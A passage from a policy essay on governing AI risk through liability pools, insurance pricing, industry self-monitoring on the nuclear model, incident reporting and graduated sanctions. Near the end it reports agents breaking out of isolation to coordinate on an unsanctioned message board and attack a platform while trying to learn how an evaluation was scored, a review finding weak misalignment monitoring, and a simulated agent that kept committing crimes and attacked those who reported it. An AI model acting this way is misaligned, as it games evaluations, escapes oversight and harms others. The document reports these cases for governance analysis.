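A pool can impose a retention without knowing anything about its members, but to offer a discount for good safeguards, it must be able to recognise them. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers will manage this for AI, because they largely failed to do it for cybersecurity.

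*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces cyber insurance to a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Those people sued, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand this market, in the hope that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, then charge less to companies that used them.

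According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry. They sent customers long questionnaires, but the answers missed important details. For example, a company could truthfully report using multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Better security made little difference to premiums, so premiums gave companies little reason to improve their security.

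Insurers also lacked good data, because companies kept most attacks quiet and attackers kept changing their methods. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the records helped someone suing the company. Brokers and customers pressed for simple assessments, and an insurer that asked for more could lose business to a competitor. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

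They expect most of this to happen again with AI, and some of it to be worse. Few AI failures become public, the technology changes quickly, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and happen often enough to be counted. For most other AI risks, they want laws requiring companies to report incidents and test their systems.

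### The case for insurers as regulators

Trout is more optimistic. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, so his employer would benefit if insurers followed his advice. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he says that he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not pay for it.

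He argues that insurance reduces harm when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. He thinks this is most likely where firms would otherwise take too little care. He expects this of AI developers because they are racing for a large market, their rivals benefit from their safety research, and they could not pay for a catastrophe. An insurer with a lot of its own money at risk would want to inspect developers and insist on safeguards.

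Trout reads the cyber record differently. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4 per cent of their premiums. He blames the pandemic for a sharp rise in claims in 2020 and 2021, and the ratio later returned to normal. But if ransomware claims were already surging in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff write, the pandemic can't fully explain the rise.

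More importantly, these figures show only that insurers collected enough money overall, which Schwarcz and Wolff don't really dispute. As Trout himself notes, the figures don't show that insurers charged careless companies more than careful ones. An insurer can make a steady profit while its careful customers subsidise its careless ones, and Ostrom's second principle is meant to prevent that subsidy.

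Trout also replies that crude premiums still do some good, because a company that uses AI more pays more and so has a reason to slow down. This defence would also apply to Friedman's formula. Trout adds that insurers can refuse to cover anyone who lacks a particular safeguard, as many cyber insurers now do with multi-factor authentication. But insurers would still need to know which safeguards work.

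His best example is nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected a serious accident about once every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once every 20,000 years. A later review of actual incidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer, although they had very little loss data. Insurers also inspect each plant and add surcharges for poor engineering, and these surcharges correlate with the regulator's findings.

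Nuclear technology changed slowly, so insurers had time to understand it. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of building a system, using it and learning from the experience takes about 50 years for a nuclear plant and eight months for an AI agent. They see this as a reason for hope because insurers will learn faster, but what insurers learn will also go out of date faster.

### Tests in place of loss records

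If past losses can't predict future ones, an insurer can test the current system instead. This is the main pricing proposal in the 2026 underwriting report by Trout and colleagues. Its 37 authors include academics and people from insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, but Trout and three others work for AIUC. Two of those four, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, are AIUC co-founders, according to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which they wrote with Trout.

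One proposal for pricing AI insurance uses two kinds of test. Performance evaluations estimate the probability of failure by measuring how often a system fails in normal use. Red teaming, where testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave, shows how bad a failure could get. The insurer multiplies the probability of failure by the cost of an incident and by how much the customer uses the system. It then adjusts for safeguards, the industry, and the risk that one fault affects many customers at once, and adds a profit margin.

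Suppose an employer screens 100,000 applicants a year (all the numbers are invented). Tests show that the software wrongly rejects one in 1,000, or 100 people a year. If 2 per cent of them win $30,000 each, the expected cost is $60,000. A 25 per cent discount for good safeguards reduces this to $45,000. The insurer adds 20 per cent because hiring attracts lawsuits, then 50 per cent for the danger of a shared fault, which brings the total to $81,000. With a 10 per cent profit margin, the premium is $90,000, though a mutual could leave out the margin and charge $81,000.

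This is close to Ostrom's second principle. The charge depends on how much and how carefully a member uses the system, and the industry adjustment fits it to local conditions. An agent that trades shares should cost more to insure than the same agent managing a shop's inventory.

But tests can supply only some of the numbers. In the example, the error rate comes from a test, while the figure of 2 per cent for those who sue and win is a guess about how people and courts will behave. If the true figure is 4 per cent, the premium should be twice as high. The multiplier for a shared fault is another guess, and Trout and colleagues accept that uncertainty is greatest here. A system might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use, and a change of model can make earlier results useless. Trout and colleagues recommend repeating the tests often, for example every quarter, and charging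 less to customers who give testers deeper access.

Some evidence suggests that pricing of this kind changes behaviour. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. They were safer than average to begin with and became 30 per cent safer while monitored. Trout and colleagues report that anaesthetists who adopted safety practices developed from pooled claims paid premiums 15 to 25 per cent lower. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though other medical advances presumably helped. In both cases people broadly agreed on what being careful meant, and Schwarcz and Wolff say this agreement is missing for AI.

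The newer evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. Some insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, and Trout and colleagues write that discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security are routine. They note that the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums than the market as a whole. But they chose that quarter by its results, so it was bound to look better, and an insurer can also lower the share it pays out by charging more or covering less. They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose over four years by about 70 per cent among insured businesses and by 250 per cent across the economy, but the businesses that bought insurance may have been more careful from the start.

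Schwarcz and Wolff describe how a commercial insurer that demands thorough tests may lose customers to a rival. A mutual would avoid this problem because its members own it and gain when it prevents losses. The members might still vote against having outsiders examine their systems.

A small mutual would struggle more with the lack of data. The ten deployers have about one large loss a year between them if they are careless, and about four in ten years if they are careful. Even after a decade, the pool would have too few losses of its own to find out which tests predict them, so it would need to learn from near misses and from other firms' failures.

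## Watching members and sharing incident reports

In Valencia, the farmer next in line for irrigation water watches the gate because any stolen water comes out of their turn. Ostrom's fourth principle calls for monitors who use the resource themselves or answer to those who do. A liability pool seems to supply such monitors automatically, since every member pays part of every other member's losses. For this reason, Friedman expects shared residual liability to lead rival developers to monitor one another.

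But the farmer watches for free, while a deployer has to pay for an audit. In the earlier pool of ten deployers that share all losses equally, a member that takes care saves each of the others $0.3 million a year. Suppose an audit costs $0.5 million and makes a careless member careful. The other nine gain $2.7 million between them, but if one of them pays for the audit alone, it loses $0.2 million. Each member wants the others audited but hopes that someone else will pay. The audit will probably happen only if the pool hires the auditor and charges everyone.

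### Borrowers who guaranteed one another's loans

Economists have tested the effect of shared liability most directly in microcredit. Lenders to poor households often put borrowers in groups and made each member liable for the others' loans. The lenders expected neighbours to keep out people unlikely to repay and to press one another to repay.

*Group versus Individual Liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) reports two experiments with a bank in the Philippines. In one, the bank removed joint liability from a random half of 169 existing lending centres. The borrowers kept their weekly meetings but no longer had to cover for anyone who missed a payment. After three years, default had not risen, and the converted centres had more members than the others. In the other experiment, the bank randomly assigned new villages to joint or individual liability. Default was no different after two years, but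 the bank created fewer individual-liability groups.

Perhaps the weekly meetings kept borrowers repaying, since they still had to face their neighbours. *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance* (Carpena, Cole and colleagues, 2013) did find a benefit from joint liability. When an Indian lender switched to it from individual liability, borrowers became about 6 per cent less likely to miss a payment. The lender did not randomise the change, so the Philippine results deserve more weight.

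A missed loan payment is much easier to see than a skipped audit. If members of a pool can't see what the others are doing, increasing their liability for one another won't help much. The pool may benefit more from regular meetings and inspections.

### Nuclear operators before Three Mile Island

American nuclear operators have been liable for one another's accidents since 1975, when Congress amended the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability. If an accident cost more than the responsible operator's insurance would pay, every operator had to contribute up to $5 million per reactor. Trout compares this to shared residual liability, because operators paid nothing until another operator had an accident.

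They did very little about it. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's standard history of the industry's self-regulation, reports that officials later remembered each utility of that period as an "island unto itself". Some utilities founded Nuclear Mutual Limited in 1973 to insure their own plants against damage, so Trout is slightly wrong to say that operators created no mutual until they had suffered a catastrophe. But he is right that they also lacked an effective body to police themselves until then, since no industry body had real authority over how plants were run before 1979.

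The small sum at stake probably explains some of this. A utility with two reactors risked $10 million, payable only after a very unlikely accident at a plant it had no right to inspect.

The operators also failed to learn from one another. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Reactor coolant escaped, but a misleading gauge showed plenty, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. Nobody was hurt. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the reactor's manufacturer and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), then disregarded warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an event. On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there made much the same mistake, and part of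 the core melted.

The insurance pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC. At the time of the accident, the primary cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a group of commercial insurers, was limited to $140 million, so the other operators never had to pay their share. Yet by December 1979 they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

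The Three Mile Island accident showed nuclear operators that one careless utility could turn the public and the government against all of them. They were "hostages of each other", as Rees's title puts it. The President's Commission also told the industry to set and police its own standards. The nuclear case is therefore poor evidence that shared liability makes firms watch one another. Operators had shared liability for four years without doing so, and started when they feared for the future of the industry.

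### How INPO inspects its members

INPO comes close to Ostrom's fourth principle. Its board consists mainly of utility chief executives, and members pay dues based on how many sites and reactors they have. Many of its inspectors work for other utilities. The NRC reports that the industry expected to lend INPO about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, in addition to those who join for 18 to 24 months. An engineer who spends two weeks examining another utility's maintenance also learns practices to use at their own plant.

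The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, about 20 people inspected each site every two years. They spent two weeks going through the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up and discussing their findings. They watched crews handle simulated emergencies and avoided checklists, which INPO thought would encourage box-ticking. Inspectors could not come from the utility they were inspecting. INPO now monitors data continuously between visits and sends larger teams to weaker plants.

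INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every plant's grade. A chief executive whose plant has a 4 must explain the grade on the spot. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1.

This peer pressure has sometimes needed help from the government. In December 1984 inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO found the owner's response inadequate and followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. Eventually the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. In 1988 a panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Trout writes that INPO caused the firings by passing damaging information to the NRC.

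INPO is also linked to the industry's insurance. In 1980 the utilities formed another mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), to provide extra cover for property damage and lost output, according to Marsh's *5 lessons from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident*. NEIL sees INPO's grades and charges less for plants with good ones. It also requires its members to belong to INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of cleanup insurance for each site, and only NEIL sells it. An operator that left INPO would therefore risk losing insurance that the NRC requires.

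NEIL pays for damage to its members' own plants, while other layers of nuclear cover pay injured neighbours. Its members therefore benefit directly from being careful, as fishers do when they leave enough fish to breed. A pool that pays only when someone successfully sues a member gives its members a weaker reason to submit to inspections like these.

Performance improved under this system. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91 per cent, and most had no such shutdowns. INPO was not the only cause, since federal regulation also became stricter after 1979. Its inspections also failed to prevent a near disaster in 2002, again at Davis-Besse, where leaking acid had eaten a cavity into the reactor vessel's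 lid, leaving only a thin steel lining at that spot. INPO blamed a weak safety culture and had every American plant study the case.

INPO shows its grades to the plants' managers, the chief executives and NEIL, but does not publish them. Members avoid using its documents in lawsuits, and INPO removes the plant's name when it circulates a lesson. This secrecy makes it safer to be frank, but people who live near a plant can't find out its grade.

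Operators who depend on one another's reputations also have a reason to keep embarrassing facts from the public. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both started to come out in court. Trout recounts that other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they abruptly did.

AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. The oil spill commission pointed out that nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of known designs. It expected oil companies to worry more than nuclear operators about revealing trade secrets and breaking antitrust law. AI developers would presumably have both worries. A visiting engineer from a competitor could learn a lot by seeing how a model is trained. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO executive, reports that even INPO is drawing up nondisclosure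 agreements so that developers of new reactors will talk to it.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Kvist of the start-up AIUC, nevertheless proposes a similar arrangement, in which a mutual of frontier developers would enforce standards and review its members' incidents.

The ten lenders could borrow INPO's methods more easily. Each could send an analyst to another lender for a week each year to check how it reviews its refusals, and the pool could read out the resulting grades to all ten chief executives. These visits would show which lenders skip their reviews, but they probably wouldn't reveal a fault in the model all ten rent, because the developer, which knows the model best, doesn't belong to the pool.

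### Why firms keep failures to themselves

The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse shows how useful an incident report can be to others. It also shows why firms provide too few of them, since most of the benefit goes to other people.

In the earlier example, one of ten lenders found that its system misread the income of seasonal workers. Suppose that writing a report costs $10,000 in staff time (all figures are invented) and adds a 5 per cent chance that the lender will lose a $2 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $100,000. The report lets each of the other nine fix the fault and avoid $40,000 in expected claims, or $360,000 in total. The report is worth writing, but a lender on its own would expect to pay $110,000 and gain nothing.

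A liability pool changes this calculation because the reporter shares both its own lawsuit and the others' savings:

| Arrangement | Cost to the reporter | Gain to the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| No liability pool | $110,000 | $0 |
| Pool that shares all losses equally | $20,000 | $36,000 |
| Pool where each member keeps 30% of its own losses | $47,000 | $25,200 |
| The same pool, but it waives the 30% for faults a member reports | $20,000 | $25,200 |

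Equal sharing makes reporting profitable but removes the reason to take care. The 30 per cent retention restores that reason but makes reporting unprofitable again. Higher contributions after a loss would have a similar effect. The arrangement in the last row keeps both incentives, because a member that skips its audits still faces the retention on any fault it hasn't reported. The pool would need a reporting deadline, however, or members would wait to report a fault until a lawsuit was certain.

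The example leaves out lost customers, which could outweigh everything in the table. Removing the lender's name from the report would help, though with only ten members, the others might guess which lender it was.

### How pilots and anaesthetists share mistakes

American aviation has used a waiver of this kind for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

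The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 they have reported to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspend the licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

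NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. They have revealed confusing charts, similar-sounding flight names and badly designed procedures, but they can't show how common each problem is, because nobody knows how many pilots stay silent. It is also hard to say how many accidents the reports have prevented, since flying became safer for many other reasons.

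Trout and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to run a voluntary database of AI incidents modelled on NASA's. It could keep reports anonymous, but it could not offer all the immunity that pilots get. The FAA can promise pilots leniency because it imposes the penalties itself, whereas NIST could not promise the lender that rejected applicants won't sue. Congress could bar plaintiffs from using the reports in court, but that might take away the applicants' best evidence. A compromise would protect the report itself but leave the lender's underlying records open to plaintiffs.

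In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists started the Closed Claims Project, in which anaesthetists read insurers' files on finished malpractice claims and record what went wrong in a standard form. Fear of lawsuits is much less of an obstacle to sharing this information because the doctors have already been sued. In a 1990 analysis of 1,541 claims, Caplan, Posner and colleagues found that breathing problems were the largest group, at 34 per cent. The reviewers thought that better monitoring would have prevented most of these injuries. Around the same time the society made it standard to monitor patients' blood oxygen during anaesthesia.

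Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to cause the sharp fall in deaths from anaesthesia. However, in the project's own later study, *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage*, Cheney, Posner and colleagues (2006) found that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage had fallen since 1975, but that this seemed unrelated to the spread of the new monitors. Breathing problems did become a less common cause of these injuries. The project had identified a real problem from the pooled claims, but it may deserve less credit for the overall improvement than Trout and colleagues give it.

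Waiting for lawsuits to end would be a bigger drawback for AI. A claim can take years to close, and by then the lender would probably have replaced the model. A pool could still learn from closed claims about mistakes that outlast any one model, such as recruiters approving every recommendation without reading it.

### What AI developers have to report

Governments have begun to require incident reports from the developers of the most capable models:

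| Law | In force | Deadline for a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | August 2025 | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority |
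| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | A state office for AI oversight |

These laws require developers to report even when they are reluctant, and the penalties for not reporting give the laws some force. But a developer can still decide that an incident falls just below the threshold, and the thresholds are high. California's law, for example, covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but it would not cover a hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of people.

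The reports also go to governments, but those who could use the warnings are mostly other developers and deployers. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish annual anonymised summaries from 2027. An annual summary may help legislators, but it would come too late for a lender whose system already has a fault that another firm has reported.

A separate part of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the bookkeeper's case. It covers providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools, and counts violations of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, as serious incidents. Once these rules apply, a vendor will have to report such a violation, but only after noticing it and finding a link to its system.

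Firms have a few ways to warn one another directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Trout thinks the Forum could be the "germ" of a body like INPO but has a very long way to go. The Forum does not inspect or grade its members.

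The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Banking, power and other industries already use such centres to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Trout and colleagues think the plan needs long-term authorisation from Congress. They also want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents, as cyber insurers have done through the company CyberAcuView. Insurers hear about losses when customers claim, so they don't have to rely on anyone volunteering a report. But they would miss incidents that never led to a claim, including most of the wrongful rejections that nobody discovers.

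In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines, and Google and Meta did not sign it, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Signatories can probably agree to share alerts about hackers, who threaten them all, more easily than alerts about their own mistakes, which competitors could exploit.

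Outside investigators can write more useful incident reports than the company involved. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation*, August 2026). They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Any developer that runs many agents at once can check for the same weakness.

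### Who the monitors answer to

Ostrom wanted monitors who answer to the users, while Stern wanted them to be independent of the users and accountable to everyone affected. INPO is much closer to Ostrom's version. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also inspects US nuclear plants, so INPO, the industry's own monitor, is not the public's only protection. In 1991 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. But it found that the NRC had sometimes decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry. AI has no regulator as powerful as the NRC, so the independence of its private monitors matters more.

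Several American proposals would have government-licensed private auditors check AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire such auditors, and Connecticut has approved a pilot with up to five of them. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their auditors. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop around for a good rating. Supporters reply that the government could revoke a lenient auditor's licence. Weil answers that a government able to recognise leniency would have much less need for private auditors.

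Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance and let the insurers monitor them, because an insurer that is too lenient has to pay the resulting claims. For the same reason, fire insurers in 1894 backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, when electricity was new and causing fires. Weil accepts that this fails for extreme catastrophes, because an insurer that would go bankrupt anyway has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones.

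A mutual's inspectors would have a similar incentive to Weil's insurers, since leniency costs the members money. But they would have little reason to look for harm that never becomes a claim. If an inspector discovered that a lender had wrongly refused 500 people and only five were likely to sue, telling the other 495 would cost the pool a lot of money. Loan applicants would be better off with an inspector whom the members can't dismiss and who has a duty to report such findings to a regulator. INPO has a limited duty of this kind. If it learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the owner hasn't reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

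METR's review of Anthropic shows what an outside monitor can add. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

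METR had also learned of examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A pool that relied on the public report alone would therefore have set Anthropic's contribution too low. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing such a critical review, but a pool can't count on every member to volunteer for one, so it would have to make access a condition of membership.

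An outside monitor also depends on employees who are willing to talk to it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

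The public accounts don't show who is right. A company has secrets that employees shouldn't share even with well-meaning outsiders. But the three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If their former colleagues now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions, the evaluator will learn less, whatever the reason for the firings.

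California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report concerns about catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Outside evaluators are not among the listed recipients. A pool could fill this gap with a contract that bars members from punishing staff for answering the pool's inspectors. The contract would also have to specify which records employees may share and through which channel, so that they know in advance what the company can object to.

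## Graduated sanctions when the AI agent cannot be punished

Under Ostrom's fifth principle, a pool whose inspector finds that a member has stopped checking its AI system's decisions would start with a mild penalty and impose heavier ones if the breaches continue. This works on a farmer, who bears the fine and remembers it the following summer. In a liability pool, the loss may come from an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions with little or no human approval of each step. The agent has no money to lose, so the penalty has to fall on a firm, which may not be the one that could have prevented the loss.

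### Why the first penalty is small

*Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) studies how European commons punished rule-breakers over several centuries, and it describes two Dutch rules with graduated sanctions. In 1621 the village of Exel decided to count everybody's sheep once a year. Villagers who kept too many paid 6 stuivers a sheep for the first offence and double for the second, with the fine for a third still to be decided. In Coevorden, a few years earlier, farmers who put unbranded animals on the common paid one daalder, then another if they ignored a reminder for eight days. After a third warning they lost the animals.

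A villager who grazed too many sheep may have miscounted. As on the Spanish canals, a small fine was enough to show him and his neighbours that someone was checking the number of animals.

De Moor and colleagues point out that Ostrom valued graduated sanctions because they are forgiving at first. Game theorists used to assume that people could share a resource only under a "grim trigger", where a single breach makes everyone stop cooperating. In a liability pool, a grim trigger would end everyone's cover after one skipped audit.

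Laboratory evidence supports Ostrom on graduated sanctions. Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, had people play a game in which they drew on a shared resource and could punish one another. Under the graduated rule, but not the strict one, a player's punishment depended on how much that player had broken the rules before. Some groups chose their rule, and the experimenters imposed one on the others. Graduated punishment worked better in the long term, and the results partly supported letting groups choose. In other experiments, people have responded more strongly to punishment under a system they voted for, so milder penalties achieved as much. But laboratory games are short, and "long term" in the 2024 study means the later rounds. Members of a liability pool might have years to find ways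 around a rule.

The historical record is less favourable. De Moor and colleagues examined the written rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. Graduated penalties were rare, at 7 per cent in the Dutch records, 1 per cent in the Spanish and none in the English. More than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules had no penalty. In England, where manorial courts had more control and villagers had less, 79 per cent of the rules had one. The Spanish commons often varied the penalty in another way, for example by charging more for an offence at night.

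Graduated penalties may still be useful despite these figures. The researchers chose commons that had lasted, so they had no failures to compare them with, and archives don't record a neighbour's informal warning. Written rules can also be harsher than practice, as they were in Castellón. But Cox and colleagues' review also linked graduated sanctions less closely to success than most of Ostrom's other principles, so this principle is less well established.

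### A chemical industry code without penalties

Some of those villages apparently managed with few penalties, but the American chemical industry did not. Its trade association required every member to adopt Responsible Care, a programme with six codes and more than 100 management practices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

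King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked without penalties. They used federal reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members were improving, but the programme doesn't seem to have been the reason.

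The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

King and Lenox's explanation is that membership gave a company a kind of informal insurance. After an accident, the company could point to the codes as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it had. A liability pool also sells actual insurance, so it would be even more attractive to a careless firm.

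It may also matter that villagers lived off their pasture, while chemical companies were mainly protecting their reputation, which they could repair without reducing their pollution.

King and Lenox suggested that an industry may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who can investigate a company and have no stake in the result. They noted that a federal regulator backed up the nuclear industry's peer pressure. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). On the Tuck School of Business' page about his research, King writes that a federal report credited the study with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

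### Five jobs of a penalty

A fine on a farmer who takes his neighbour's water can serve five purposes. It deters him and others from breaking the rule, conveys information about what happened, and reassures those who kept the rule. It also compensates the neighbour if the neighbour receives the money, and prevents a repeat if the farmer can't afford another fine. When an AI agent causes the loss, no single penalty is likely to serve all five purposes.

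The law treats an AI system as property. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that an AI system can't hold rights, owe duties or be sued, and that Idaho and Utah have passed laws that forbid granting it personhood. An agent is also easy to replace. A firm can run a thousand copies, delete one that misbehaves, and start another with no memory of the incident.

| Job | On the AI agent | On the deployer | On the developer |
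|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Only if its training or instructions make it respond to penalties | Yes, if the expected penalty exceeds what it saves | Yes, if the pool or a court can reach it |
| Compensation | No, it owns nothing | Yes, up to what it can pay | Yes, up to what it can pay |
| Information | Its logs help, but it may not explain itself reliably | It knows how its staff used and supervised the agent | It knows the model and can warn every customer |
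| Preventing repeats | Yes, by restriction, retraining or shutdown | It can add human approval or stop using the agent, but often can't alter the model | It can fix the model for everyone |
| Reassurance | Little, if no firm bears a cost | Yes, if other members see it pay | Yes, if deployers see it pay |

Suppose an agent at one deployer sends $2 million of clients' money to the wrong accounts. Switching it off prevents further losses but doesn't recover the money. A fine on the deployer deters others, but it compensates the clients only if the fine is paid to them. In California, the deployer can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The deployer can require a person to approve large payments, but if the fault is in the model, only the developer can remove it.

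Even if the developer does not belong to the pool, the deployers have some power over it, because the pool can refuse to cover losses from a faulty version of the model until the developer fixes it. If ten deployers then stop using that version, the developer loses ten customers. This works best against a small vendor that needs the business, since a large developer might not notice the loss.

The pool also has to decide whose record a breach goes on. If it treats every new copy of an agent as a first offender, it will never get past issuing warnings. A deployer's record should therefore carry over when it replaces the agent. Also keeping a record for each version of the model would help the pool assign blame. If six deployers have the same problem with the same version, the developer is more likely to be at fault than all six deployers.

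### How AI agents respond to penalties

Some researchers have tried penalising agents directly. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, put ten agents running on xAI's Grok model in a simulated town where they could work, vote, steal and attack one another. Agents could report a crime, and the simulation penalised the offender if the evidence supported the report.

In one simulation study, 54 of the 57 penalties went to an agent called Anchor. The median time before a penalised agent committed another crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also attacked the agents that had reported them.

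Anchor had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The experiment therefore tested whether a penalty could override an instruction, and for Anchor it could not. The other agents may have been more responsive. In an earlier study they committed 39 crimes with no penalties, 18 with penalties, and 9 when a signed record of every action made each genuine report provable. But total crime was higher with penalties because Anchor committed so many crimes.

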